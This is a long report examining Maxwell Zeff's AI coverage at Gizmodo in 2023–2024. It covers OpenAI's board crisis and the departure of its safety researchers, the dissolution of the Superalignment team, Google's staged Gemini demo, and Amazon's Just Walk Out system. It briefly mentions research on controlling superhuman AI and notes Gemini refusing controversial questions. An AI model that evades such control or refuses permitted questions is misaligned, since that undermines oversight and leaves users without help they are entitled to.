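# Maxwell Zeff's AI reporting at Gizmodo, 2023–2024

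## Zeff's job at Gizmodo and how the stories were made

Maxwell Zeff is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence for Gizmodo, a technology and science news site, until June 2024. He worked there during the AI boom that followed the release of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Technology companies were making large claims for their AI products, and Gizmodo covered those claims in short daily stories that were often sceptical and often joking. Zeff's stories included coverage of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. He wrote most of them quickly, and several started from another outlet's reporting.

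Before joining Gizmodo, Zeff was an intern at Bloomberg News and Connecticut Public Broadcasting and a production assistant at the television channel MSNBC, according to Roush (2024) in *Gizmodo reporter Zeff is departing*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. He graduated from the University of Massachusetts. In the notice, published on 21 June 2024, Roush gave no reason for Zeff's departure beyond a new opportunity. This was a job at TechCrunch, which Roush (2024) announced on 8 July in *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer*. Zeff moved to WIRED in November 2025.

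Neither of those notices gives Zeff's starting date, and nor does *Maxwell Zeff*, the author biography that TechCrunch had put up by July 2024. He was presumably still writing for Bloomberg in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed, because WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, told his staff in a memo that Zeff had written some of Bloomberg's first stories on the crisis. Roush (2025) reproduced the memo in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*. Zeff was at Gizmodo by the first week of January 2024, when its *Weekend Tech Roundup January 06, 2024* (2024) carried his name on five of ten items. He had probably been there for some time, since someone who had just started would be unlikely to write half of a weekly round-up.

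Descriptions of the job differ slightly. Roush wrote in the departure notice that Zeff covered artificial intelligence. Barrett, in a memo welcoming him as a new colleague, wrote that he covered AI policy and content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions about what users may post. Neither description reflects how much he wrote on other subjects.

### Gizmodo in those months

Peter Rojas created Gizmodo in 2002 as part of Gawker Media, Nick Denton's network of blogs. Gawker went bankrupt, and the broadcaster Univision bought the site in 2016. Univision sold it in 2019, and the new owners named the group G/O Media. Zeff worked for G/O Media for nearly all of his documented time at Gizmodo.

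G/O Media, then Gizmodo's owner, laid off staff in November 2023, the month of OpenAI's leadership crisis. Gizmodo's science editor, Rose Pastore, became executive editor in December, according to a later Talking Biz News report on her promotion to editor in chief. G/O Media then sold the site to Keleops, a European media company. The sale came before Zeff left. A job advertisement that Talking Biz News ran before the notice about him already mentioned the new owner. No public evidence links the sale to his departure. The advertisement sought a senior reporter who could cover daily news, which gives some idea of what the newsroom needed. The newsroom was also small, or became so. A labour contract under Keleops covered 14 people, though that figure dates from after Zeff left and may not include every editor.

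Gizmodo's house style was jokey. According to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Wrote a Terrible Gizmodo Article*, the site asked ChatGPT in December 2022 to write an article in a "light and casual" tone, expecting a passable copy of its own blogging style. The attempt went badly, partly because the chatbot kept inserting false information. Gizmodo's style was the same a year later. *Sam Altman Tried on Steve Jobs’ Turtleneck This Week*, about OpenAI's first developer conference, says in its second line that Altman, the company's chief executive, had not worn the turtleneck. *Sam Altman’s Return, the Mysterious Q, and More of the Top AI* news addresses readers who have fallen behind on the "robot uprising". *AI Agents, Cybertruck Fails, and the Founder of Truth Social* opens by saying that one story had overshadowed everything else that week, then names it as the toxic environment Altman had allegedly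 created at OpenAI. The joke depends on the reader expecting a different story, probably about Donald Trump, the founder in the headline.

Zeff wrote in the same tone. His item on new age-verification laws in Montana and North Carolina is a series of double meanings about Pornhub. In an item on a fall of nearly 10% in the price of Bitcoin, he asked who the culprit might be and then pointed, as a joke, to Jim Cramer, a television host who had offered advice on the currency the day before. The example matters for reading the AI stories because a joke like this is worded as an accusation, and readers who see only the headline have to guess whether it is serious. The jokes also express opinions about companies without attributing them to anyone.

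### How an aggregated story is made

An aggregated story is a news story built mainly on another outlet's reporting, which it credits, sometimes with a new comment or detail added. Most general technology sites run many of them. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Another outlet publishes a report. Its reporters have done the expensive part: finding the document, persuading the source to talk, reading the lawsuit.
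2. The second reporter writes a shorter version, credits and links to the first, and adds background or a joke.
3. The reporter asks the company concerned for comment. The story often goes up before an answer arrives, with a line to that effect.
4. If the company answers, the reporter adds its statement and marks the story as updated. By then many people have read the earlier version.

Two of Zeff's items relied on other outlets' reporting. In the January round-up he wrote, crediting Axios, that a mutual fund run by Fidelity now valued X, formerly Twitter, at 71.5% less than the $44 billion Elon Musk had paid for it. In February he wrote, crediting Ars Technica, about a class action accusing Amazon of steering shoppers to worse deals through its "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase buttons. The Amazon item survives in a weekly round-up from Quartz (2024), a business news site that G/O Media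 also owned. Ars Technica reported the plaintiffs' allegation, Zeff summarised that report, and Quartz summarised Zeff's item. The two-sentence Quartz summary still includes both "allegedly" and "according to the complaint".

This method does not always work well. If the first outlet made a mistake, the second will normally repeat it, since nobody has gone back to the document. If the first outlet was careful, some of that care may be lost when 1,500 words are cut to 300. But a second reporter who asks a company for comment sometimes gets a reply that the first did not, which adds something new to the aggregated story. The round-up items are too short to show whether Zeff asked for comment in these two cases. Each story has to be checked separately for steps three and four.

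Some of Zeff's short articles were not aggregated from other outlets. In April 2024, he wrote two about a deposition Musk had given in a defamation suit, one of them a selection of highlights from the newly released transcript. Readers can check a story like that against the court record.

### Quartz copies

While G/O Media owned both sites, Quartz republished Gizmodo stories, often under a new headline. The copies are useful now because they kept Zeff's name, but they can mislead in two ways.

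First, a story that appears on both Gizmodo and Quartz can look as if two outlets confirmed it. Zeff's April 2024 story about Microsoft offering the image generator DALL-E to the US military ran on both sites. The one-sentence summary on Gizmodo's front page and the one on Quartz differ only by a pair of commas. Both wrongly attribute DALL-E to "Azure OpenAI", Microsoft's cloud service for selling access to OpenAI's models, when OpenAI made it. The two versions share the same wording and the same error, and they count as one piece of reporting.

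The dates can also mislead. Quartz's author page, *Maxwell Zeff*, which collects the copies, gives each story a single date, and for 17 of the 24 stories on one stretch of the list, it is the date of an update. An update may mean that a company replied, or that an editor fixed a typo or changed a headline. Readers therefore can't tell from the date when Gizmodo first ran a story, or whether it included the company's side from the start.

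### What he wrote about

That part of the author page lists 24 stories from 20 March to 15 April 2024, about seven of them on AI. It is the best available record of a month of Zeff's work.

| Subject | Stories | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and automation | 7 | DALL-E and the military; Amazon's checkout system; uses for chatbots |
| Household explainers | 4 | Air fryers; microwaves with the door open |
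| Trump Media and its investors | 3 | The company as a "meme stock" |
| Elon Musk and X | 3 | The deposition; a feature that Threads launched first |
| Apple | 2 | Spyware warnings; a lawsuit against an engineer |
| Surveillance | 2 | Street kiosks that collect phone data |
| Network research | 2 | Faster data transmission; longer phone battery life |
| Facebook | 1 | The end of its streaming service |

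Seven is a generous count, because only four of the stories mention AI or an AI product in their headlines. These are the DALL-E story, one on OpenAI's use of YouTube videos as training material, one on Jon Stewart's complaint that Apple had stopped him making a programme about AI, and a list of things chatbots can do. The other three are about automation more broadly. Two cover Just Walk Out, the Amazon system that let shoppers leave without passing a till, and the third lists ten supposed feats of automation that people were secretly performing.

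Quartz lists half of the 24 stories as two-minute reads. Only six take five minutes or more, and four of those are the household explainers, including one on air fryers. The other two, Zeff's longest AI stories that month, are about hidden human work, meaning work done by people inside a product that its seller presents as automatic. They are the second Just Walk Out story and a list of similar cases, which at seven minutes is the longest of the 24. The stories on OpenAI's training data and on DALL-E take two and three minutes.

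This list is Quartz's selection, and it probably tilts towards business, given the site's readers, though it includes air fryers. None of the other items that carry his name is about AI. Five are in the January round-up, one is the Buy Box item, and one, on advertising in Amazon's Prime Video, is in the round-up of 3 February (Quartz, 2024). That makes seven AI stories out of 31. The figure is not a reliable measure of his whole output, because two sets of editors chose which stories to list, but it suggests that "AI reporter" at Gizmodo meant a general news reporter with a specialism. Twenty-four stories in under four weeks is more than one per working day, which leaves little time for original investigation and probably explains much of the reliance on other outlets.

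### Whose story is it?

Many stored copies of Gizmodo's pages are missing the writer's name after the word "By", so establishing who wrote a given story takes some care.

This report attributes a story to Zeff if it still carries his byline, appears on his Quartz author page, is credited to him in a weekly round-up, or is cited elsewhere under his name. Gizmodo's January round-up puts the writer's name after most items. The Quartz round-ups credit him as "Maxwell Zeff / Gizmodo" but list their own reporters, such as Michelle Cheng, by name only. The Quartz author page calls him a "Staff Reporter", as if he worked for Quartz. A story with none of this evidence is credited to Gizmodo, with the writer unknown.

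An AI story without a byline can't be attributed to Zeff on its subject alone, because Thomas Germain and Lucas Ropek were also writing technology news for Gizmodo in January 2024. The only AI item in that month's first round-up, on Microsoft's new Copilot key, has no name attached. The turtleneck piece, part of Gizmodo's regular AI industry column "AI This Week", also has an empty byline in the stored copy. The column's opinions about Altman and OpenAI should not be attributed to Zeff unless the instalment carries his name.

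### OpenAI, for readers new to it

OpenAI comes up more than any other AI company below, and its structure in 2023 was unusual. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation and later added a commercial company, which sells ChatGPT. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without a vote from investors. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

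OpenAI's mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its stated aim is to make such systems safe and beneficial. Because the definition covers only work, a system could meet it without being conscious or resembling a person in any other way. The definition also leaves questions open, such as how to count "most" work and who does the counting.

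In July 2023 OpenAI launched the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people before anyone built them. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. With a chatbot, people can mark the bad answers, and developers can train the system on those marks. That stops working once a system is so capable that people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about a month before Zeff left Gizmodo.

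## Altman's firing and the departure of OpenAI's safety researchers

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In its announcement, quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023), the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. It expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive until Sunday, when the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, hired Altman and Brockman for a new research team, and most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them. Altman was back as chief executive by Wednesday 22 November.

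No known Gizmodo story from those days carries Zeff's byline, and the site's later accounts have no confirmed author. Gizmodo's *OpenAI fires and then rehires Sam Altman*, an item looking back on 2023, treated the episode as "corporate spectacle". It correctly reported that the board gave Altman only minutes' notice, that nearly every employee threatened to quit, and that only one director, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, kept a seat throughout.

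A February 2024 story about the researcher Andrej Karpathy leaving OpenAI is less accurate. Gizmodo (2024) wrote that a "researcher-filled board" had "mysteriously fired" Altman, but only one of the four directors who fired him, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was an AI researcher. The others were D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre.

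### Why the board acted

The board said it fired Altman because he had not been honest with it, but many observers suspected a dispute over safety. During the crisis, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published a detailed report that drew on research for Hao's 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. In a note on the report, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) found it strong support for the safety explanation and described deep disagreements inside OpenAI over commercial speed and safety research. Shear, however, denied that the board fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

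There was also a power struggle. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and Sutskever then won over several directors. Three other directors had left earlier that year. If they had stayed, the four votes to fire Altman would not have been a majority.

Much of the detail that came out later supported the board's complaint about Altman's honesty. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published a book on Altman and OpenAI in 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, or that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI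 Startup Fund. He maintained that he did not benefit from the fund.

Murati gave similar evidence under oath in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins. In a video deposition heard in May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounted in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Her testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a rival AI company. The jury rejected Musk's suit that month, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman, because the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form.

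Honesty and safety are therefore hard to separate as explanations for the firing. In both GPT-4 examples and in Murati's, though not in the startup fund example, the complaint is that Altman gave colleagues false or incomplete information about safety reviews. In May 2024 Gizmodo wrote that safety concerns had "reportedly" led the board to act, which was partly right but left out the directors' complaint that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. A slide published with the story, *The Old OpenAI Board*, quoted Toner as saying the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company.

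In Altman's favor, lawyers hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report of their work, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The power struggle better explains why the firing failed. The directors were reluctant to give their reasons, even to senior staff. Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain or resign. Murati had helped document Altman's conduct, yet she worked to bring him back. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

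### What a missing signature shows

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Gizmodo responded with *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship*, a list of people who had left since the crisis. The byline is blank, and the copy at Quartz doesn't make clear who wrote it. Gizmodo checked the names on its list against a copy of the November staff letter.

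The signatories of that letter demanded that the remaining directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Gizmodo reported that 738 of 770 employees eventually signed. The fullest copy it could find, from The New York Times, had 702 signatures. Six people on Gizmodo's list were missing from that copy: Leike, Karpathy, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe.

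The copy had the names of 702 of the 770 employees, so 68 were missing. Of these, 36 signed later, bringing the total to 738, and 32 never signed. An employee whose name was missing was therefore slightly more likely than not to have signed in the end. Other counts weaken the evidence further. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave 747 signatures by the end of Monday 20 November, which would mean that 45 of the 68, about two thirds, signed after the Times made its copy.

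Gizmodo acknowledged that the six "may have signed the later version", but added that in that case they seemed to have been the last to do so, and it called such people "laggards". The delay was probably a matter of hours, because Fortune (2023) reported just over 500 signatures on the same Monday that ended with 747. Some people may have been asleep, travelling or on leave. Leike is the clearest case against reading much into a missing name, because he wrote on X during the crisis that the board should resign.

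Gizmodo's list has ten people on it, but Toner and McCauley were directors, not staff. Six of the eight staff are missing from the 702-name copy of the letter, while fewer than one would be expected to be missing from a group of eight typical employees. The other two, Sutskever and Pavel Izmailov, had signed. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing. Fast Company Middle East listed Izmailov among the people who hadn't signed, but his name is on an earlier copy with 514 signatures.

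Gizmodo chose these people, so they weren't a random sample, and the missing signatures may have influenced its choice. A separate count also suggests that alignment researchers were slower or less willing to sign, though it covers only nine people. All nine had co-written an OpenAI paper on explaining what individual parts of a language model do, and were still at the company in November 2023. When about 700 employees had signed, five of the nine (56%) were among them, compared with 91% of all staff.

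Signing is also weak evidence of agreement. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and the crisis threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some signatories became critics. Steven Adler left OpenAI and called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). Adler and three other signatories, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe and Anish Tondwalkar, later signed an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to escape its nonprofit's control, Fortune reported.

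For Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, a data company checked the names of all 702 people who signed against public employment records and found that 41, about 6%, had left by September 2024. Of the 68 people missing from the copy, at least six, or 9%, had already left by mid-May. The difference is in the direction Gizmodo implied, but one or two more or fewer departures would change it a lot.

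### Who was jumping ship?

The individual cases are more mixed than the headline suggests. It implies that safety staff were choosing to leave, and readers would naturally assume that safety was the reason.

| Person | On the 702-name copy | Exit | Reason, where known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Resignation, May 2024 | No safety complaint; said he was confident in OpenAI |
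| Jan Leike | No | Resignation, May 2024 | Company priorities, including safety |
| Andrej Karpathy | No | Resignation, February 2024 | Personal projects; denied any "drama" |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | No | Dismissal, April 2024 | Alleged leak to journalists |
| Pavel Izmailov | Yes | Dismissal, April 2024 | Alleged leak to journalists |
| William Saunders | No | Resignation, February 2024 | Safety, as he explained later |
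| Daniel Kokotajlo | No | Resignation, April 2024 | Lost confidence in OpenAI's conduct around AGI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | No | Resignation, April 2024 | None given |

When the story ran, only Kokotajlo had publicly given a reason of the kind the headline suggests. Gizmodo's slide *Ilya Sutskever & Jan Leike* said it was unclear whether safety concerns had anything to do with the two resignations, and its slide *William Saunders* said his reason was unclear too. Leike gave such a reason the next day. Saunders later said in an interview, covered in Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, that he hadn't wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI". Three of the eight people in the story had then given such reasons, so the headline looks better in hindsight than it did on the evidence Gizmodo had. It never fitted Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired,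 or the two directors.

Some of Gizmodo's smaller claims are inaccurate. It wrote that "some infamous Silicon Valley entrepreneurs" had replaced the ousted directors. The first two newcomers were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who had started companies of his own, and the economist Lawrence Summers. In March 2024 the board added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony general counsel and the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, and Altman regained his seat. Of these, only Taylor and Altman are Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, and "infamous" is an opinion. Fortune (2024) described the change more accurately in August, writing that people with technology and business backgrounds had replaced a "mostly technical and academic" group.

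Gizmodo's *Andrej Karpathy* calls Karpathy's former teacher, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, "another outspoken AI safety advocate". Three months later, Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed Li among the prominent researchers who think the AI safety community overstates the threat to humanity. People use "AI safety" for everything from biased chatbots to human extinction, and Gizmodo switches between those meanings in its list without telling readers.

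### Two versions of the 17 May story

On Friday 17 May 2024, Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team, and Gizmodo published an aggregated story the same day, *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*. In the early version, OpenAI had not immediately responded. The blogger Alec Muffett republished a later version under the same title (Muffett, 2024). There, OpenAI's press office first refers Gizmodo to a post by Altman, and a spokesperson then explains that the work will be "more deeply ingrained across research". The company added that the change had begun "weeks ago" and that it would move the team's members and projects elsewhere.

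The update made the story much fairer, since the early version had Leike's criticism and nothing from OpenAI. It also confirmed the breakup, because OpenAI was now describing it, but the headline kept the word "reportedly".

Other problems remained in both. Gizmodo wrote that Leike had "vaguely" explained his exit after fighting with OpenAI's leaders over "core values". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) gives his phrase as "core priorities". A dispute over priorities is about where money, staff and computing power go, which is more specific than a clash of values. Gizmodo also left out his line about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products", which most other outlets led with. It dated the team's best-known paper, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, to "earlier this year", but the team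 had published it in December 2023.

Leike complained in particular about computing power. Training and testing large models takes many specialised chips, and a research team can't run its experiments without them. When OpenAI launched the team, it promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, a pledge that Fortune (2024) recalled when the two leaders resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account and said access had worsened after the November crisis. Another source disputed part of that account.

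OpenAI argued that alignment work does more good when the people building the models also do it. A researcher inside a product or training group can change the model itself, while a separate team can produce papers that nobody applies. Google and Meta had reorganised their own safety teams and argued much the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*. Altman agreed publicly with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do", and Brockman wrote, in a post signed by both men, that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Axios noted that critics of such reorganisations say a dedicated team has its own resources and someone to argue for it when executives make decisions.

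If integration was working, the researchers should have continued their work elsewhere in the company with enough computing power, whereas if OpenAI was winding the work down, they should have left or moved to other topics.

### OpenAI's safety teams since then

The researchers' departures count against OpenAI's account. Wired had reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, would take over the research, but he left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. That month, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future AGI remained. OpenAI had meanwhile grown from roughly 770 employees to 1,700, according to Sherwood News, so by these figures the group shrank from about 4% of the staff to about 1%. But Kokotajlo had left in April and may have missed new recruits, and his estimate depends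 on whom he counted.

Kokotajlo also told Goldman that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, as OpenAI had promised. Leike's main complaint had been about computing power, but no published figures show how much these researchers received.

OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee within two weeks of the Superalignment team's breakup. The committee makes recommendations on safety decisions across OpenAI's projects, while the Superalignment team did research on an unsolved problem. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, nevertheless described the committee as a new team with the same charge as the old one, under Altman's leadership.

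In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. By February 2026 it had disbanded that team as well and moved all seven members to other jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The article's writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The move only partly resembles the events of 2024, because this team was small and had a broader, less technical purpose. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He had left by the summer of 2026, as had the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

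The reported disbanding of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, is more disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Engadget, a technology news site, published a story based on that report. OpenAI then told Engadget that the team still existed. Engadget added the denial in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologised for its error and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. In 2024 OpenAI's late reply had confirmed the main point of Gizmodo's story, but this time its reply contradicted Engadget's. The Financial Times and OpenAI gave similar accounts of the new arrangement and disagreed mainly about whether it still counts as a team. The Financial Times described senior staff in separate teams taking over areas such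 as biological and cyber risk, while OpenAI described research leaders for each area who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

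## Google's Gemini demonstration and Amazon's checkout system

*10 Modern ‘Mechanical Turks’*, which Zeff published on Gizmodo in April 2024, collected feats of automation that had depended on people. The original Mechanical Turk was a chess-playing machine from 1770 that toured the world for decades with a strong player hidden inside. Zeff opened with Amazon's checkout technology, and later examples included a drive-through ordering system and Google's promotional video for Gemini, its new AI model. He wrote that companies were rushing out AI before it was ready and that many were "propping up phony AI models with human workers".

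The people in these cases were doing different jobs, and some of the jobs fit that description much better than others. Hidden human work can mean any of the following:

- People do the task. The customer thinks a machine is playing chess or taking an order, and a person is doing it.
- People check or label the machine's output. The machine gives an answer, and a person confirms it, corrects it or marks it up so that developers can train a better version.
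- People stage the input. The machine gives the answer, but someone has first selected, simplified or explained the material where the audience can't see.

Without people working it, the chess machine would never have made a move. A system that loses the people who check its output keeps running, but it makes more mistakes and improves more slowly. A model can still answer without the people who staged its prompts, but someone else has to prepare the question.

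Presto, the drive-through company on the list, is the case most like the chess machine. In August 2023 it claimed that its voice system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". Four months later it was claiming "up to 95%" of orders without "restaurant staff intervention", as Zeff reported in Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* (2023), an aggregation of Bloomberg's reporting. By then Presto had also disclosed that off-site workers, in places such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of interactions, which leaves fewer than 30% with no human help. The revised claim could still be true, because the off-site workers aren't restaurant staff.

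"Help" is a vague word, though. In The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023), a republication of the Bloomberg report, the workers' job is to make sure the AI "doesn't mess up". That sounds like checking, but according to the headline they run almost everything. Zeff's own wording also became stronger. In December he wrote that a person had to "help out" with 70% of orders. By April, in Gizmodo's *Automated Drive-Thrus*, he wrote that workers listened to customers and entered orders by hand "more than half the time". The 70% figure covers help of any sort, so it doesn't show how often a person took the whole order.

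### How Google made the Gemini video

Google unveiled Gemini on 6 December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it a person draws, makes gestures and moves objects around a table while Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud. Gemini is multimodal, meaning it can work with images and other material as well as text. The video got a million views in about a day, according to TechCrunch.

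Gemini hadn't been watching or listening. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called the video "a feat in spin", was the first to report how Google had made it:

1. Google's staff filmed the hands, drawings and objects.
2. They picked still frames from the footage.
3. They gave Gemini those stills along with typed prompts, some of which contained hints or worked examples.
4. They cut the delays, shortened the answers and dubbed in the spoken questions afterwards.

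Google itself had published many of the real prompts on launch day. In *How it's Made*, Chen (2023) showed Gemini three pictures of a hand one at a time. Gemini interpreted the closed fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen then showed all three together and typed "Hint: it's a game", and Gemini answered that he was playing rock, paper, scissors. In the video, a hand silently makes the gestures and Gemini recognises the game at once.

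The cup trick differs more from what viewers saw. In the video, Gemini seems to follow a ball of paper under moving cups without help. Chen's version began with written instructions numbering the three positions, followed by two complete examples. Each had pictures of a swap, the numbers of the cups that had moved and the resulting state, written as "empty, ball, empty". Gemini then had to work out from pictures which cups had moved in a third swap and update the state. This tests visual reasoning, but much more narrowly than following cups as they move. Chen acknowledged that Gemini sometimes got it wrong, particularly when the swap involved two empty cups.

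In the video, Gemini is asked whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the right order. The typed prompt included a hint that the video omits, telling Gemini to consider their distance from the Sun. Oriol Vinyals, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, later posted a version in which Gemini answered correctly without the hint, although earlier instructions had told it that it was an expert on planets.

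### "Completely real"

Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice-president in charge of its chatbot, defended the video at a conference. She called it "completely real" and said that "all the prompts and the model responses are real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She added that Google had shortened parts of the video and had disclosed this.

She was probably right about the responses. Even TechCrunch, which called the video "faked" in its headline and refused Google's request to change the word, accepted that Gemini appeared to have produced the answers. Her claim about the prompts is true only of the ones Google's staff typed, because viewers heard different ones. The note under the video, quoted in TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits*, disclosed only reduced delays and shortened answers. Viewers had to follow a link to Chen's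 post to learn that Google had used still images and typed prompts.

Vinyals described the video better when he wrote that it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like", a remark that Tom's Hardware also reported in *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. Such films are normal for technology companies, but it is hard to see how this one can also be a completely real demonstration.

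Zeff's Gizmodo entry, *Google's Gemini Demo*, called the video "doctored up". He wrote that Google had sped up and edited it, and that people had fed Gemini "long, text and image prompts" to get any answers. Most of this is accurate, though "long" fits the cup trick better than the rest, since several of Chen's prompts were a single sentence. The entry doesn't mention that the answers were Gemini's own. Zeff had been more cautious in his December story on Presto, where he wrote only that competitive pressure "may have caused Google to exaggerate" what Gemini could do.

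The Gemini video could reasonably be counted among cases of people doing work credited to AI. Understanding a video includes picking out the moments that matter and realising that the gestures are a game. Google's staff picked the three important moments from several seconds of footage and helped the model recognise the game. But no hidden person supplied an answer, and anyone with access to the model could have typed the same prompts.

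Google also used still frames when it tested a later model on real video, so using them was not in itself a trick. *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* describes a system that took one frame per second and in most tests looked at no more than 256 of them. Software chose those frames, while people chose the ones used in 2023. The 2023 video was misleading about how much help Gemini needed, but it is a poor match for Zeff's headline, "When Automation Is Just Humans in Disguise".

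Zeff also wrote that, four months later, what the video showed was "still nowhere close to reality". This was fair for live conversation about live video, which Gemini users couldn't yet have. Google added live camera video to spoken conversations in the Gemini app in 2025. By 2026 the version for outside developers accepted video and supported real-time conversation, and a Google DeepMind engineer was teaching people to build study tools with it, according to AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (2026). Zeff's other evidence, that Gemini could "barely even respond to controversial questions", was weaker. Refusing to discuss a subject usually reflects a company's rules and reveals little about whether the model can follow a moving cup.

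### Gizmodo's other Gemini stories

Neither of Gizmodo's main news stories about Gemini from those months can be credited to Zeff. Germain wrote the launch story, *Meet Gemini, the AI That Google Says Is Way, Way Better*, and presented the comparison with OpenAI as a message Google wanted people to hear. The February 2024 story on Gemini's pictures of people, *Google Pauses Gemini’s Image Generator After It Was Accused of Being Racist*, has no confirmed author.

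The second episode concerned Gemini's image generator and involved no hidden human work. Google had added the generator to the chatbot about three weeks earlier, and users found that it produced Black Nazi soldiers and a Black medieval British king. It also produced a female pope, and gay couples when users had asked for straight ones, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes, and companies adjust them to show a wider range of people. Google's adjustment had affected requests for historical images in which the people's appearance was a matter of record. Elon Musk called the results "racist and anti-civilizational". On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

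Gizmodo's writer tested Gemini for this story, but Zeff's Gemini entry doesn't appear to have involved any testing. The writer confirmed that image generation was off in parts of Europe and asked again for the medieval king. Gemini responded with a written description instead of an image, and a reminder about "artistic freedom".

Google also responded differently this time. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, called some of the images "inaccurate or even offensive" and apologised. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*, reported that Google's cofounder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up" and blamed poor testing. Google probably admitted the problem quickly in part because any user could type a prompt and get the embarrassing picture. Nobody outside Google could rerun the December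 video, and Google hadn't specified which version of Gemini it used.

### Amazon's checkout and the people in India

In shops with Just Walk Out, Amazon's till-free system, shoppers identify themselves at the entrance, take what they want and leave. Cameras and weight sensors detect when someone takes an item off a shelf, software determines what it is and who took it, and Amazon sends a receipt later.

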